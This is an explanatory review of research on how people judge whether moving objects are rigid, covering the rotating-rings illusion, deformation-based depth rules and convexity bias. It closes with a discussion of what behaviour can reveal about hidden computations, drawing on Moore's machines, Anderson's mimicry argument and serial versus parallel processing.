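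For the strongest stretching along the line of sight, the points were typically less than a millimetre from the ellipse on the screen, so a rigid object turning at an uneven speed fitted the whole sequence almost perfectly. For stretching across the line of sight, no ellipse fitted well. An observer with imprecise measurements could combine all 100 frames and still give the ratings that Norman and Todd collected. The same argument applies to lengths and angles. Small errors affect estimates of acceleration more than estimates of velocity, so even an observer who used both would do worse on tasks that need a third view.

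Perotti and colleagues made displays that are harder to explain in this way. They assigned a fixed velocity to every point on the screen, and each of 5,000 dots moved with the velocity of the point it had reached. Rotating solids rarely produce such a *constant flow field*, because their bumps and hollows move with them and change the velocity at each point. The exception is a solid that spins about its own axis of symmetry, such as a vase.

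When all the dots moved horizontally, every pair of frames was consistent with a rigid object, but the curves plotted over the whole sequence were far from elliptical. Six observers still gave these displays an average rating of 0.98 on a scale where 1 meant completely rigid. When the dots moved in different directions, so that a single pair of frames could reveal the deformation, the displays looked clearly non-rigid. Rotating the whole picture as well did not significantly change the ratings, as expected if people discount that rotation before comparing the paths.

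Wire figures gave a similar but less extreme result. Perotti and colleagues made four kinds of non-rigid figure, only one of which could be detected as non-rigid from two views. The contrast between that kind and all the other displays accounted for 53% of the variation in the ratings. The contrast between rigid figures and the other three non-rigid kinds accounted for only 3%, though it was still statistically significant. The figure whose corners turned at different rates deviated most from an ellipse, yet people found its deformation the hardest to see.

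People giving ratings might be able to detect the hidden deformations but not consider them important. Perotti and colleagues therefore asked four observers to classify displays as rigid or non-rigid, and told them after each answer whether it was correct. With up to 280 frames of a flow field, the observers never exceeded 80% correct. They might have reached that level by noticing that the apparent peaks and valleys stayed in one place on the screen. When the researchers rotated the picture so that this clue no longer helped, performance fell to chance.

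Tolerance of small deviations could still explain some of these cases. Short stretches of the curves from constant flow fields are nearly straight, so an observer who combined only a few frames at a time might miss the deformation. But how closely the curves fit an ellipse over the whole sequence clearly does not predict what people see. People rely mainly on pairs of views and make limited use of longer sequences, which probably includes detecting whether the dots speed up together.

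### How precisely people measure motion

Limited sensitivity to acceleration may explain why a third view helps so little. A *Weber fraction* is the smallest change in a quantity that people can detect, divided by the quantity itself. A Weber fraction of 0.05 for speed means that people can just notice when one dot is moving 5% faster than another. Todd collected typical values from many experiments.

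| Quantity | Typical Weber fraction |
|---|---|
| Velocity or displacement in the image | under 0.05 |
| Acceleration in the image | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Lengths in different directions, or angles, in space | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Todd and Bressan themselves estimated 0.25 for lengths and 0.5 for angles, so the lower end of the last range is approximate. All these values for spatial judgements are still far higher than those for velocity.

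The earlier example of a dot on two objects, one about twice as deep as the other, shows how demanding the task is. Over three views, the dot slows by about 3% on the deeper object, which turns 3° between views, and by about 11% on the flatter one, which turns 6°. If people need a change in speed of about 20% to notice it, they will miss both. Longer rotations produce larger changes, but to use them, an observer must relate views that are further apart in time.

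Strong perspective also helps test whether the information or the observer sets the limit, because two views then contain the information and a third is unnecessary. Yet Todd reports a Weber fraction of about 0.3 for comparing lengths in different directions in this case. People still do badly, so the lack of a third view cannot be the only difficulty.

### Estimating depth from image deformation

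The affine account explains why people confuse objects that differ by a stretch in depth, but not why they see any particular depth. In another experiment by Todd and Norman, people judged the height of the ridges on a rotating corrugated surface relative to the distance between them. Their estimates rose steadily with the true height but were too large.

One simple rule for estimating depth would be to multiply the range of speeds in the image by a constant. An observer using this rule would see the same object as deeper when it turns faster. Jeffrey Liter, Myron Braunstein and Donald Hoffman found this effect with dots scattered through a volume, but Todd and Norman found that the perceived depth of corrugated surfaces stayed about the same over large changes in speed. Either the rule does not apply to all displays, or people can sometimes correct for speed.

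Fulvio Domini, Corrado Caudek and colleagues developed a more specific rule based on a quantity called *def*, short for deformation. Caudek and Rubin (2001), in *Segmentation in structure from motion*, describe how to calculate it from the image. Let *u* be a dot's velocity across the image and *v* its velocity up the image. Then

def = √[(∂*u*/∂*x* − ∂*v*/∂*y*)² + (∂*u*/∂*y* + ∂*v*/∂*x*)²]

The four fractions are the rates at which the two velocities change from place to place. Def measures how quickly a small patch of the image changes shape, ignoring any uniform expansion or rotation. Two views of three dots are enough to estimate def.

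For a flat surface turning about an axis parallel to the screen, def equals the surface's slant multiplied by its turning speed. Slant is the tangent of the angle between the surface and the screen, so a surface at 45° has a slant of 1 and one at about 63° has a slant of 2. If the first turns at 20° a second and the second at 10°, both have the same def, so def alone cannot distinguish them. According to Domini, Caudek and their colleagues, people use a rule of thumb to estimate slant and turning speed from def, so they can misjudge both predictably.

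This rule and the affine account make different predictions about a rigid object made of two flat faces with different slants. Both faces turn at the same speed, but the steeper one has the larger def. An observer who takes a larger def as a sign of faster turning should see the steeper face turn faster, so the object should not look rigid. To an observer who only checked whether two views fitted a rigid object, it should look rigid. Domini, Caudek and Proffitt's experiments on misjudged turning speeds, described earlier, support the rule on this point.

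Caudek and Rubin describe other tests, in which George Andersen asked people to distinguish moving dots on corrugated surfaces from moving dots scattered through a volume. Performance varied with the density of the dots and the height and spacing of the corrugations, as an analysis of def predicted. These effects would not be expected if people recovered the full Euclidean shape.

Caudek and Rubin studied displays in which dots on two transparent surfaces move through one another. Their model calculates def for every group of three dots and searches for values that occur unusually often. With 150 dots, there are 551,300 groups. If half the dots lie on each surface, about a quarter of the groups lie entirely on one surface. If the surfaces are flat and have different defs, the values for these groups form two peaks, while the values for the mixed groups are widely scattered. The number of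 peaks gives the number of surfaces, and the groups in each peak show which dots belong together.

The model therefore implies that people should have trouble separating two surfaces with the same def, even if they differ in both slant and speed. An ideal observer who looked for rigid groups over three views could separate them. Caudek and Rubin report that people's performance in five experiments was consistent with the model. This supports the idea that people use def. The experiments test the rule for slant and speed less directly, because separating surfaces doesn't require a particular estimate of depth.

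Perceived depth may also depend on more than def. Braunstein, Liter and James Tittle asked people to judge the angle of a turning fold whose ridge ran across the axis of rotation. People saw too much depth, but the error shrank when the researchers also compressed the image sideways. Differences in speed from top to bottom depend on the fold's depth, its turning speed and the slant of its ridge, but differences from side to side depend only on turning speed and slant. People may therefore use the side-to-side differences to correct their depth estimates. This correction might also explain why the corrugated surfaces did not look deeper when they turned faster.

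### Helmholtz's puzzle

People often see the wrong depth and still report that the object is turning rigidly. The nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz noticed this puzzle in distortions of stereoscopic vision, and Todd points out that it also arises for structure from motion.

Suppose an observer overestimates depth by 20%, about the error in some of these experiments. An egg-shaped object 12 centimetres wide and 10 deep should look 12 deep, and therefore round. After a quarter turn, the object is 10 centimetres wide and 12 deep, so it should look 14.4 deep, or 44% deeper than it is wide. Why doesn't the observer see it change shape?

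Todd's answer, which he traces to the psychologist James Gibson, is that people may not perceive lengths in space directly. Instead, they may perceive more abstract properties, such as which parts are nearer and which surfaces are flat, and see motion as rigid when these properties stay the same. When asked for a length or an angle, they would estimate it using a rule of thumb, which may vary between people and displays. If Todd is right, the observer never saw the ball as having a definite depth, so the ball did not later have to look egg-shaped.

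Norman and Todd's wire figures support this answer only in part. People did not notice when a figure stretched along the line of sight, even by a large amount. Such stretching preserves affine properties, keeping flat surfaces flat and parallel lines parallel. But stretching across the line of sight preserves them too, and people did notice that. Constant affine properties are therefore not enough to make an object look rigid. People seem to tolerate changes mainly in depth, the direction they measure worst and the only one that an incorrect depth scale affects.

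The deformation rule suggests a different answer. If people estimate depth afresh from each brief stretch of motion, they may never compare the shape they see now with the one they saw a quarter turn ago, so they could overlook the change from ball to egg. But they should notice when two parts of an object seem to turn at different speeds at the same moment, so some rigid objects should look non-rigid.

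## Rigid objects that look non-rigid

When one ring is fixed on top of another at an angle and the pair rotates on a turntable at moderate speed, most people see the upper ring wobble or roll over the lower one. At a slower speed, they see a single rigid object. Qasim Zaidi first noticed the effect more than thirty years ago at a tyre shop in Texas, where one tyre seemed to roll over another on top of a high pole. Maruya and Zaidi used computer-drawn rings in *Object Rigidity* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024) to find out which internal processes make the object look rigid or non-rigid.

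### Three movements with the same image

A plain ring can move in three different ways and produce exactly the same images. Let *p* be a point on a ring lying flat, *L* a fixed tilt, and *T*(*a*) a turn by angle *a* about the vertical axis. If the ring's turning speed is *ω*, the position of the point at time *t* is

- rotating: *T*(*ωt*) *L* *p*
- wobbling: *T*(*ωt*) *L* *T*(−*ωt*) *p*
- rolling: *T*(*ωt*) *L* *T*(*ωt*) *p*

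The operations apply from right to left. A wobbling ring spins backwards in its own plane as fast as its tilt moves round the axis. Its high side therefore travels round the axis while each point mainly bobs up and down, like a coin settling on a table. A rolling ring spins forwards in its own plane. A plain circle looks the same however far it has spun, so all three movements produce the same image.

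Marks and corners remove the ambiguity. If there is a red patch where the rings join, the patch stays at the join when the object rotates rigidly and slides away from the join when the rings wobble. An ideal observer could recognise rigid rotation when the rings have marks or corners, but would have to guess or rely on a prior when they are plain. Better performance with marked rings therefore does not by itself show that people have a separate process for following marks. The effect of speed is better evidence of how people process the images, because an ideal observer would do equally well at every speed.

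### Changing the speed and the shape

Ten observers looked at the join and pressed a button to report whether the rings were rigidly connected. The join moved at 0.6, 6 or 60 degrees of visual angle per second as it crossed the line of sight. For the smaller rings, these speeds were about 2, 18 and 180 turns a minute. Nine of the ten objects were rigid, and the tenth had circular rings that really wobbled.

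| Joined rings | Reports of non-rigidity |
|---|---|
| Plain circles | About 25% at the slow speed, 60% at the medium speed and 90% at the fast speed |
| Circles with a gap or red paint at the join | Fewer, especially at the medium speed |
| Octagons | Fewer still |
| Squares | Almost none |
| Long ellipses | Fewer than for circles |
| Wide ellipses | About the same as for circles |

The preprint describes the 25% as reports of rigid rotation, but the rising trend it describes makes sense only if they were reports of non-rigidity. The abstract also describes every shape as looking non-rigid at high speed, but in the detailed results the squares are an exception.

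Reports for the rotating and wobbling circles agreed almost perfectly, as they should for identical images. At the fast speed, people also saw several copies of the rings at once. Maruya and Zaidi photographed the screen with an exposure of 1/6400 of a second and found no extra copies, so the ones people saw came from their visual systems.

SUNY Optometry's *Tire Illusion*, an online demonstration from Zaidi's institution, presents the effect as a counterexample to the rigidity assumption. Plain circles are a weak counterexample to Ullman's strict claim because they have no points for an observer to match between views. Octagons are a stronger counterexample because they have corners and still looked non-rigid more often as they turned faster. But the corners may blur at high speed, in which case the visual system would not receive the points it needs to find the rigid interpretation.

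### Motion energy and feature tracking

Maruya and Zaidi explain the effect of speed with two processes for measuring motion. The first uses *motion-energy detectors*, modelled on cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. Each detector covers a small patch of the image and responds best to one direction and speed. It filters the changing image with two drifting striped patterns a quarter of a cycle apart, squares the two results and adds them, so its response doesn't depend on exactly where the stripes fall. Maruya and Zaidi simulated 2,000 detectors at each place and used the preferred velocity of the one with the largest response as the velocity there.

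A small patch usually contains only a short piece of contour. If a straight edge slides along itself, nothing in the patch changes, so the detectors register only movement at right angles to the edge. This is called the *aperture problem*. If an edge sloping 10° from the horizontal moves sideways at 10 units a second, the detectors register a movement of only 1.7 units a second, almost straight up or down. A ring moving sideways therefore produces strong vertical signals wherever its outline is close to horizontal, and a real wobble would also produce vertical movement there.

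*Feature tracking* avoids this problem by using places where the movement is unambiguous. The simulation first looks for corners and sharp bends, where shifting a small window in any direction changes the window's contents. It then finds the best match for each feature in the next frame, which gives how far and in what direction the feature has moved.

A second part of the process combines motion-energy signals around these features. Suppose two edges sloping at 45° in opposite directions meet at a corner. One seems to move up and to the right at 1.41 units a second, and the other down and to the right at the same speed. Both signals could only come from the whole corner moving directly to the right at 2 units a second. When the signals are ambiguous, the simulation gives more weight to slower movements. It also reduces the influence of signals far from any feature, to imitate attention.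 Finally, it adds the results of both parts.

Earlier experiments with moving stripes had suggested that feature tracking works only at slow speeds and that motion energy requires a minimum speed. The ring experiment therefore relies on the premise that changing the speed changes the relative influence of the two processes. Adding a gap or some paint mainly helps feature tracking, which predicts the main pattern, that marks help most when the rings turn slowly enough for people to follow them.

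### What the trained network contributed

To find out which movement each set of signals resembled, Maruya and Zaidi generated 9,000 velocity patterns from random dots, half from rotation and half from wobbling. They trained an artificial neural network on 6,300 of them, and it classified 99.85% of the other 2,700 correctly. It then classified the motion-energy signals from the rings as wobbling with a score of 99.6% for every shape and speed. For the feature-tracking signals, the score for wobbling was 10 to 20%.

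This supports the idea that the two processes favour different percepts, but the 99.6% is less conclusive than it seems. The network had to choose between rotation and wobbling, and was trained on dots whose velocities were almost exactly correct. Signals distorted by the aperture problem might be confidently classified as one movement even if they didn't closely resemble either. Maruya and Zaidi used the network only to recognise patterns and did not claim that the brain works the same way.

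They then mixed the two sets of signals in proportions that depended on the speed. If *M* is the motion-energy pattern and *F* the feature-tracking pattern, the network received

*w* × *M* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

At each speed, they tried values of *w* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that best matched the observers' average reports. The best value rose with speed, as the explanation requires. The model matched the average for each speed well but matched the reports for individual shapes less closely, with an *R*² of 0.64, where 1 would mean that it reproduced all the variation in the reports. At the fast speed, the observers' reports varied with shape, but the model's predictions hardly varied.

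### From 0.64 to 0.95

Neither process explains why the rings sometimes seem to roll, because rolling would require signals running along the contour, which neither produces in the simulations. People also see a plain circle roll when it slides along a straight line. In a separate experiment, eight observers judged whether each ring was rolling about its own centre. They reported rolling more often at higher speeds and less often when the rings had gaps, paint or corners.

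Maruya and Zaidi attribute this illusion to a prior that depends on shape. People expect a circle to roll more readily than a square, perhaps because a circle looks the same after any turn. The final model therefore multiplies the network's output by a prior based on the number of turns that leave the shape looking unchanged and the average strength of its corners. This raised *R*² to 0.95.

That figure shows that these ingredients can reproduce the pattern of reports. It is weaker evidence that the brain combines them in this way, because Maruya and Zaidi fitted the model to the same reports it was meant to explain. For each speed, their equations have five adjustable numbers: the mixing proportion *w*, the weights of the two shape measures, a constant, and an overall scale. They fitted these to that speed's average reports for only nine shapes.

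The good fit also might not depend much on the two motion processes. The network's output accounted mainly for differences between speeds, and the shape measures for most of the differences between shapes. Since the influence of shape can change with speed, a model with no motion processes might fit nearly as well if the weights on the shape measures were refitted at each speed. The changing weights also make the prior harder to interpret. A prior is normally an expectation that people bring to the display, but Maruya and Zaidi acknowledge that corners may become less effective at high speeds because the visual system blurs them.

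It would be more convincing to fit the model to circles and squares and then predict the reports for octagons, or to predict the reports at a new speed. Choi and colleagues came closer to this in their second experiment, where a part that changed length looked rigidly attached at the wrong angle. If the object turns through 45° until the part points directly sideways, while the part's length changes to *x* times the original, a part of constant length would have to lean by

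*θ* = arctan(1/*x* − 1)

to give the same ratio of image lengths at the beginning and end. A part that shrinks by a factor of 1.48 should therefore seem to lean away by about 26°. This formula has no adjustable numbers, and it predicted the angles set by the five observers surprisingly well, although a version that let them misjudge the object's orientation did better.

### Turning the display on its side

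In *Anisotropy of object non-rigidity*, Maruya and Zaidi found that rotating the image of the rings by 90° makes them look much less rigid. They showed four observers two pairs of rings side by side at the medium speed. One pair turned about a vertical axis, as before, and the other about a horizontal axis. The observers chose the horizontal-axis pair as the less rigid one 95% of the time. An object's rigidity does not depend on its orientation, so an ideal observer would have no reason to choose one pair over the other.

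The rings turning about a horizontal axis also looked narrower and longer than those turning about a vertical axis, and narrow rings had looked less rigid in the earlier experiments. Maruya and Zaidi tested whether this difference in shape explained the effect by letting observers stretch the rings until the two pairs matched. Matching them took a stretch of about 20 to 30% and reduced the difference in apparent rigidity by at most about 40%. The researchers then stretched both pairs further, so that the rings turning about the vertical axis were much narrower. If the narrower shape were responsible, observers should now have chosen these rings as less rigid. They still chose the rings turning about the horizontal axis 80% of the time, so apparent shape cannot be the whole explanation.

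Maruya and Zaidi looked for the rest of the explanation in the primary visual cortex (V1). In cats, more V1 cells respond best to horizontal contours than to vertical ones, and those cells also respond to a narrower range of angles. *Fundamental Failures of Shape Constancy Resulting from Cortical Anisotropy* (Cohen and Zaidi, 2007) had already used differences of this kind to explain why some textured shapes look deeper when they are upright than when they are oblique. Maruya and Zaidi's simulation assumed that the same imbalance affects cells that respond to motion.

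In the simulation, this imbalance pushed the estimated velocities towards the horizontal. A ring turning about a vertical axis moves sideways, so the distortion makes its signals look more like rigid rotation. When the axis is horizontal, the ring moves up and down, and the same distortion makes its signals look more like wobbling. Maruya and Zaidi measured the resemblance on a scale from 0 for pure rotation to 1 for pure wobbling, by comparing how much each pattern of velocities expands, rotates and deforms over time.

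| Simulated cortex | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| All orientations equal | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Imbalance measured in cats | 0.48 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the network's output for motion-energy signals from an ordinary rotating ring is closer to wobbling than to rotation, but not at the wobbling end of the scale.

This explanation has support beyond the *R*² of 0.95, because the imbalance came from recordings of cells and not from fitting the observers' answers. The simulation also correctly predicted that stretching the rings would reduce the effect without removing it. A simulated cortex with no imbalance predicted no difference at first and an increasing difference with more stretching, the opposite of what happened. However, Maruya and Zaidi used recordings from cats to explain what people saw, because more recent recordings from primates gave the relative numbers of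 cells but not how selective they were. They also simulated only a single ring. The experiment makes early distortions of motion a plausible cause, but another stage that distorted the signals in the same direction could have the same effect.

### A preference for hills over valleys

In some displays, people's expectations about shape seem to be enough to make a rigid object look non-rigid. Choi, Feldman and Singh reported an example in a 2024 talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *3D Perception* session. They made a square surface with a hill on one half and a valley on the other, then rotated it rigidly. People often saw two hills on a surface that seemed to fold or twist.

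This is possible because orthographic images allow depth reversal. If an observer reverses only the half with the valley, they see the valley as a hill, and that half appears to turn the opposite way. The two halves then seem to fold along the surface's central vertical axis if the surface turns about that axis, or to twist if it turns about a horizontal one.

| Axis of rotation | Non-rigid reports, orthographic | Non-rigid reports, perspective |
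|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 93% | 31% |
| Horizontal | 53% | 10% |

The researchers interpret this as competition between a preference for *convex* parts, which bulge towards the viewer, and a preference for rigidity. They varied the strength of each. Rounded half-ellipsoids, which they considered more convex, produced more non-rigid reports than smoother bumps did. Larger rotations, which would require more folding or twisting, produced fewer non-rigid reports. Perspective helped people see the rigid surface but did not eliminate the illusion.

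*A Convexity-Bias Model* (Choi, Feldman and Singh, 2025) presents a model that replaces the valley with a hill by moving each point along its line of sight. The model reproduces the non-rigid percepts and the difference between orthographic and perspective displays. A simple rule that assigns depth from relative motion could not explain the results. This counts against at least one version of the by-product claim, in which people calculate depth from image speed. But both reports are conference abstracts, and neither gives enough detail to judge how well the model fits individual observers.

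Independent evidence supports the influence of convexity. Tanrikulu, Froyen and colleagues (2024) showed people two regions of dots moving in opposite directions on either side of a shared border. Both the border's shape and the pattern of dot speeds affected which region looked nearer, but shape had the stronger effect.

### Separating motion signals from convexity

The rings and the hill-and-valley surface probably look non-rigid for different reasons. A thin, flat ring has no valley to see as a hill, and a preference for hills does not explain why painting the join matters. As for the surface, structure-from-motion displays normally contain dots, which avoid the aperture problem, so feature tracking should have favoured seeing it as rigid.

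A single set of displays could test the two explanations against each other. An experimenter could draw the hills and valleys with large, smooth loops, like the contour lines on a map. One version would show two hills, and another would show a hill and a valley. The loops would be either plain or marked with small gaps, and the surface would turn either slowly or quickly through the same range of angles.

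| Display | Prediction from motion energy and feature tracking | Prediction from convexity |
|---|---|---|
| Two hills, plain loops, fast | Non-rigid | Rigid |
| Hill and valley, marked loops, slow | Rigid | Folding |
| Hill and valley, plain loops, fast | Non-rigid | Folding |
| Two hills, marked loops, slow | Rigid | Rigid |

The first two displays are the diagnostic ones. If people saw both as non-rigid, they would probably have both tendencies. This is quite possible, because Maruya and Zaidi's model already includes expectations about shape. Observers should also report which way each half seems to turn, since a yes-or-no question about rigidity would not distinguish folding from wobbling. Before testing anyone, the experimenter would need to run the images through simulated motion-energy detectors to check that the plain loops produce signals resembling non-rigid movement.

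### How well people see real deformation

Despite these illusions, other experiments show that people can be good at distinguishing an object's movement from changes in its shape. In *Discerning nonrigid 3D shapes from motion cues*, Jain and Zaidi (2011) asked people to judge the cross-sections of tubes covered with moving dots. People were equally sensitive to differences in shape whether the tubes were rigid or flexing. A model that assigned depth from the local speed of the dots predicted their performance better than some other models of shape from motion. The same kind of rule failed on Choi and colleagues' surface, so it may be useful for some shapes but not be the general method.

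Van Zuijlen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used more realistic images in *Optical material properties affect detection of deformation of non-rigid rotating objects*. Their object was a complicated knot that turned 90° in half a second. The 25 participants saw two knots in each trial, one rigid and one being squeezed or released, and chose the one that deformed. The knot was matte with dots, glossy, mirrored or transparent. Highlights and reflections slide across the surface of a turning object, so an observer who relied on tracking fixed surface points should have found some of these materials much harder.

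The knot's material made little difference to how well people detected deformation. They needed slightly more deformation when the knot was transparent, but did about as well with glossy knots as with matte ones. In one view, they could have detected the deformation just by watching the knot's height. The researchers added a view from 45° below, where this clue was much less useful, and found the same small effect of material. The result held under three kinds of lighting and, in a second experiment, for another type of deformation.

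At the medium speed, observers called the smaller plain rings non-rigid about 60% of the time, and the knot turned faster than those rings. Yet the two results are compatible. Choosing the more deformed of two knots is close to a Class A task, because it requires only that the two movements look different. Someone could do it even if the rigid knot also seemed to wobble a little. A preliminary experiment, in which people saw one knot at a time and judged whether it deformed, gave consistent results, so the choice of task probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The knot also had shading, shadows and parts that passed in front of one another, which the plain rings lacked.

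Seeing an object from more viewpoints can make it much easier to judge whether it is rigid. He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, showed people pairs of irregular wire cubes in a virtual-reality headset and asked which was moving rigidly. With a fixed viewpoint, people were right 99% of the time when the other cube deformed sideways, but only 67% when it deformed in depth and 62% when it deformed vertically. In a second experiment, the viewpoint changed as people moved their heads, and accuracy for the two harder directions rose to 97%. The analysis included only five people, and all of them had already practised the task, so some of the improvement may have come from experience.

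## What behaviour leaves undetermined

The final model of the joined rings matched people's reports closely, but a model with no motion processes might have matched them nearly as well. New displays could probably show which model is better. Other pairs of hypotheses predict the same response to every possible display, so no choice of display can separate them.

A class of hypotheses is *identifiable* if only one hypothesis in it would fit all the permitted observations. Formally, no two hypotheses in the class have the same *P*(*h*), where *P*(*h*) is everything that hypothesis *h* predicts about those observations.

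Whether behaviour identifies a single hidden computation depends on which candidates are allowed and on what counts as a different hypothesis. If only rigid objects are allowed, three orthographic views of four points that do not lie in one plane identify the object, apart from its mirror image in depth. If the object may deform in any way, the same views leave every depth open. Colour matches show that the eye reduces each light to three numbers, but any reversible mixture of those numbers fits the matches equally well, so the matches identify one hypothesis only if all such mixtures count as the same.

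### Machines with hidden states

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter could learn about a simple machine by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs, without opening it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Each state produces one output, and the current state and input symbol together determine the next state.

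Some differences between machines never appear in their behaviour. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a very small example. One machine has two states, both of which display 0, and it always stays in the state it starts in. Another has a single state that displays 0. No input could reveal that the first machine has an extra state.

However, the full set of responses does determine the smallest machine that would produce them. Calude and colleagues construct it by merging all the states that would produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. They prove that no smaller machine has the same behaviour, and that any other machine of that size and behaviour differs only in the names of its states. An outsider who knew all the responses still could not tell whether the real machine was that small.

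An experimenter who has the complete plan of a machine may still be unable to find out which state it started in, even if the machine has only four states.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

To distinguish state A from state B, the experimenter must start with input 0, because input 1 takes both to state C. To distinguish A from C, the experimenter must start with 1, because 0 takes both to state D. Either choice destroys evidence that the other would have revealed. Having several copies of the machine in the same state would solve the problem. Researchers can usually arrange this with a neural network by restarting it, but not with a person, because each trial may change the person a little.

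Moore also proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would respond differently to a further test. So no finite experiment can identify a machine if all the experimenter knows is that it has finitely many states. But if the experimenter also knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify it, apart from differences that never affect its outputs.

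That experiment may be too long to carry out. Moore's example was a machine like a combination lock. It displays 0 until someone enters one exact sequence of symbols, and any wrong symbol sends it back to the start. Until someone completes the sequence, the machine looks just like one with a single state that always displays 0. If the combination has six symbols, each chosen from ten, there are a million sequences to try. At one sequence a second, this takes up to about eleven and a half days. Each symbol added to the combination multiplies the time by ten.

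A language model reads text as a series of fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sequences of six fragments, and trying them all at a billion a second would take roughly 500 billion years.

The search becomes easy if the lock leaks information about its intermediate steps. If it took slightly longer to respond to a correct symbol than to a wrong one, an experimenter could find the symbols one at a time, in at most 60 tries. This is one reason psychologists studying hidden steps measure response times as well as responses.

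### Pictures, statements and mimicry

In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People generally took longer the further the letter was tilted from upright, as if they were turning a mental picture of it. Some psychologists concluded that mental images have a picture-like format. Others thought the mind stores them as *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, just as it stores what people learn from words.

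Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not determine which representation mental imagery uses. A representation by itself predicts no behaviour. A theory also needs a process *E* that encodes each stimulus as an internal state, a process *T* that changes one state into another, and a process *D* that turns a state into a response. Experiments can only test the representation and these processes together, so a theory with a different representation can make the same predictions if its processes compensate for the difference.

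His proof shows how to find those processes. Let *f* translate each state of the first theory into a state of the second, and let *f*⁻¹ translate it back. The second theory can then use

*T*′(*i*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*i*))) and *D*′(*i*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*i*))

The second theory translates its state *i* into the first theory's format, applies the first theory's operation, and translates the result back. It passes through a matching series of states and gives the same responses.

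Suppose that two calculators double numbers, but one stores the number itself and the other stores its logarithm to base 2. Given 8, the first changes 8 to 16. The second stores 3, which it can convert back to 8, double to 16 and store as 4. It could also just add 1 to 3. Either way, it ends up with 4 and gives the answer as 16. Anderson points out that the process the proof guarantees may be needlessly complicated, and that a simpler one often exists.

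He applied this to the tilted letters. In his picture model, a grid of filled and empty squares turns in small steps until the letter is upright, and the model then compares it with a stored grid. In his propositional model, a list describes the letter's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the letter's axis. Turning the letter changes only those directions, so the model adjusts them by a small amount at each step. Both models take longer for letters tilted further, and he thought changing an angle slowly was no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

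The proof requires that the translation between representations lose no information. A statement that the ball is to the left of the box cannot mimic a picture that also shows how far apart they are, because a question about the distance would expose the difference. Behaviour can therefore reveal what information a representation keeps, even if it cannot reveal the format. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) called it a fallacy to assume that an invertible function links the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This is a good reply when the rival theories keep different information, as theories proposed by psychologists often do, but it doesn't refute the proof when a lossless translation exists.

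The premise about timing is more doubtful. To match the first theory's response times, the second has to translate, transform and translate back in the time that the first needs for the transformation alone. Anderson allows the second theory's operations to run as fast as necessary, because too little was known about the brain to rule this out. Sometimes the second theory's operations must be slowed down. A calculator that doubles a number digit by digit takes longer for longer numbers, whereas one that adds 1 to the number's base-2 logarithm, stored at fixed precision, always takes about the same time. To match the first calculator's times, the second would need delays that grow with the length of the number and play no part in the doubling.

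The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also favoured propositions, but rejected Anderson's conclusion. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same behaviour was *relative complexity evidence*, which shows that some inputs require more processing than others. Such evidence counts only if theorists cannot give each operation whatever speed fits the data. Pylyshyn therefore wanted independent evidence about the mind's basic operations. He proposed that a basic operation should not change with what a person knows or wants. If people's goals alter how fast they seem to rotate an image, the speed cannot be a fixed property of some mental medium.

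Anderson partly agreed that forced explanations count against a theory. Cooper's results suggested that complexity slows people down when they match verbal material but not when they match shapes. A theory with a single code for both could reproduce this, but only by supposing that people hold back some capacity when matching words. Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might eventually show whether the mind has one code or several. A single code seemed simpler to him, but three seemed more efficient, because programming languages work better with separate formats for lists, grids and strings. He did not expect either criterion to show whether a given code was pictorial.

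The mimicry argument is sound for theories that can pair any process with any representation, at any speed. Pylyshyn's reply narrows this class of theories. Theories are testable under either position, because an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model that mimics it.

### One at a time or all at once

The same difficulty arises in determining whether a system works on several items one at a time or all at once. In Saul Sternberg's memory task, people took about 38 milliseconds longer for each extra digit on the list, and he inferred that they compared the digits one by one. In the early 1970s, James Townsend showed that a system that compares all the digits at once can produce exactly the same times.

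Suppose a serial system makes one comparison at a time. Each takes 38 milliseconds on average, and its chance of finishing at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has already run. A parallel system starts all the comparisons together but shares a fixed capacity between them. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, so the first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining three then share the capacity, and the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average. The two systems have the same average times and the same spread of times around the average.

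A parallel system that runs every comparison at full speed is easier to recognise.

| Digits on the list | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, full speed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 152 ms | 79 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 228 ms | 93 ms |

Sternberg's straight line therefore counts against the system in the last column but not against the one that shares its capacity.

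Later designs separated more of these possibilities by changing how quickly individual items were processed. For example, two signals might each take 100 milliseconds to process if bright and 150 if dim. In one task the person must process both signals before responding, and in the other, processing either one is enough. If the serial system processes the signals in random order, the average times are as follows.

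| System and task | Both bright | One dim | Both dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both needed | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Parallel at full speed, both needed | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Parallel with shared capacity, both needed | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Serial, either enough | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Parallel at full speed, either enough | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Parallel with shared capacity, either enough | 200 | 200 | 300 |

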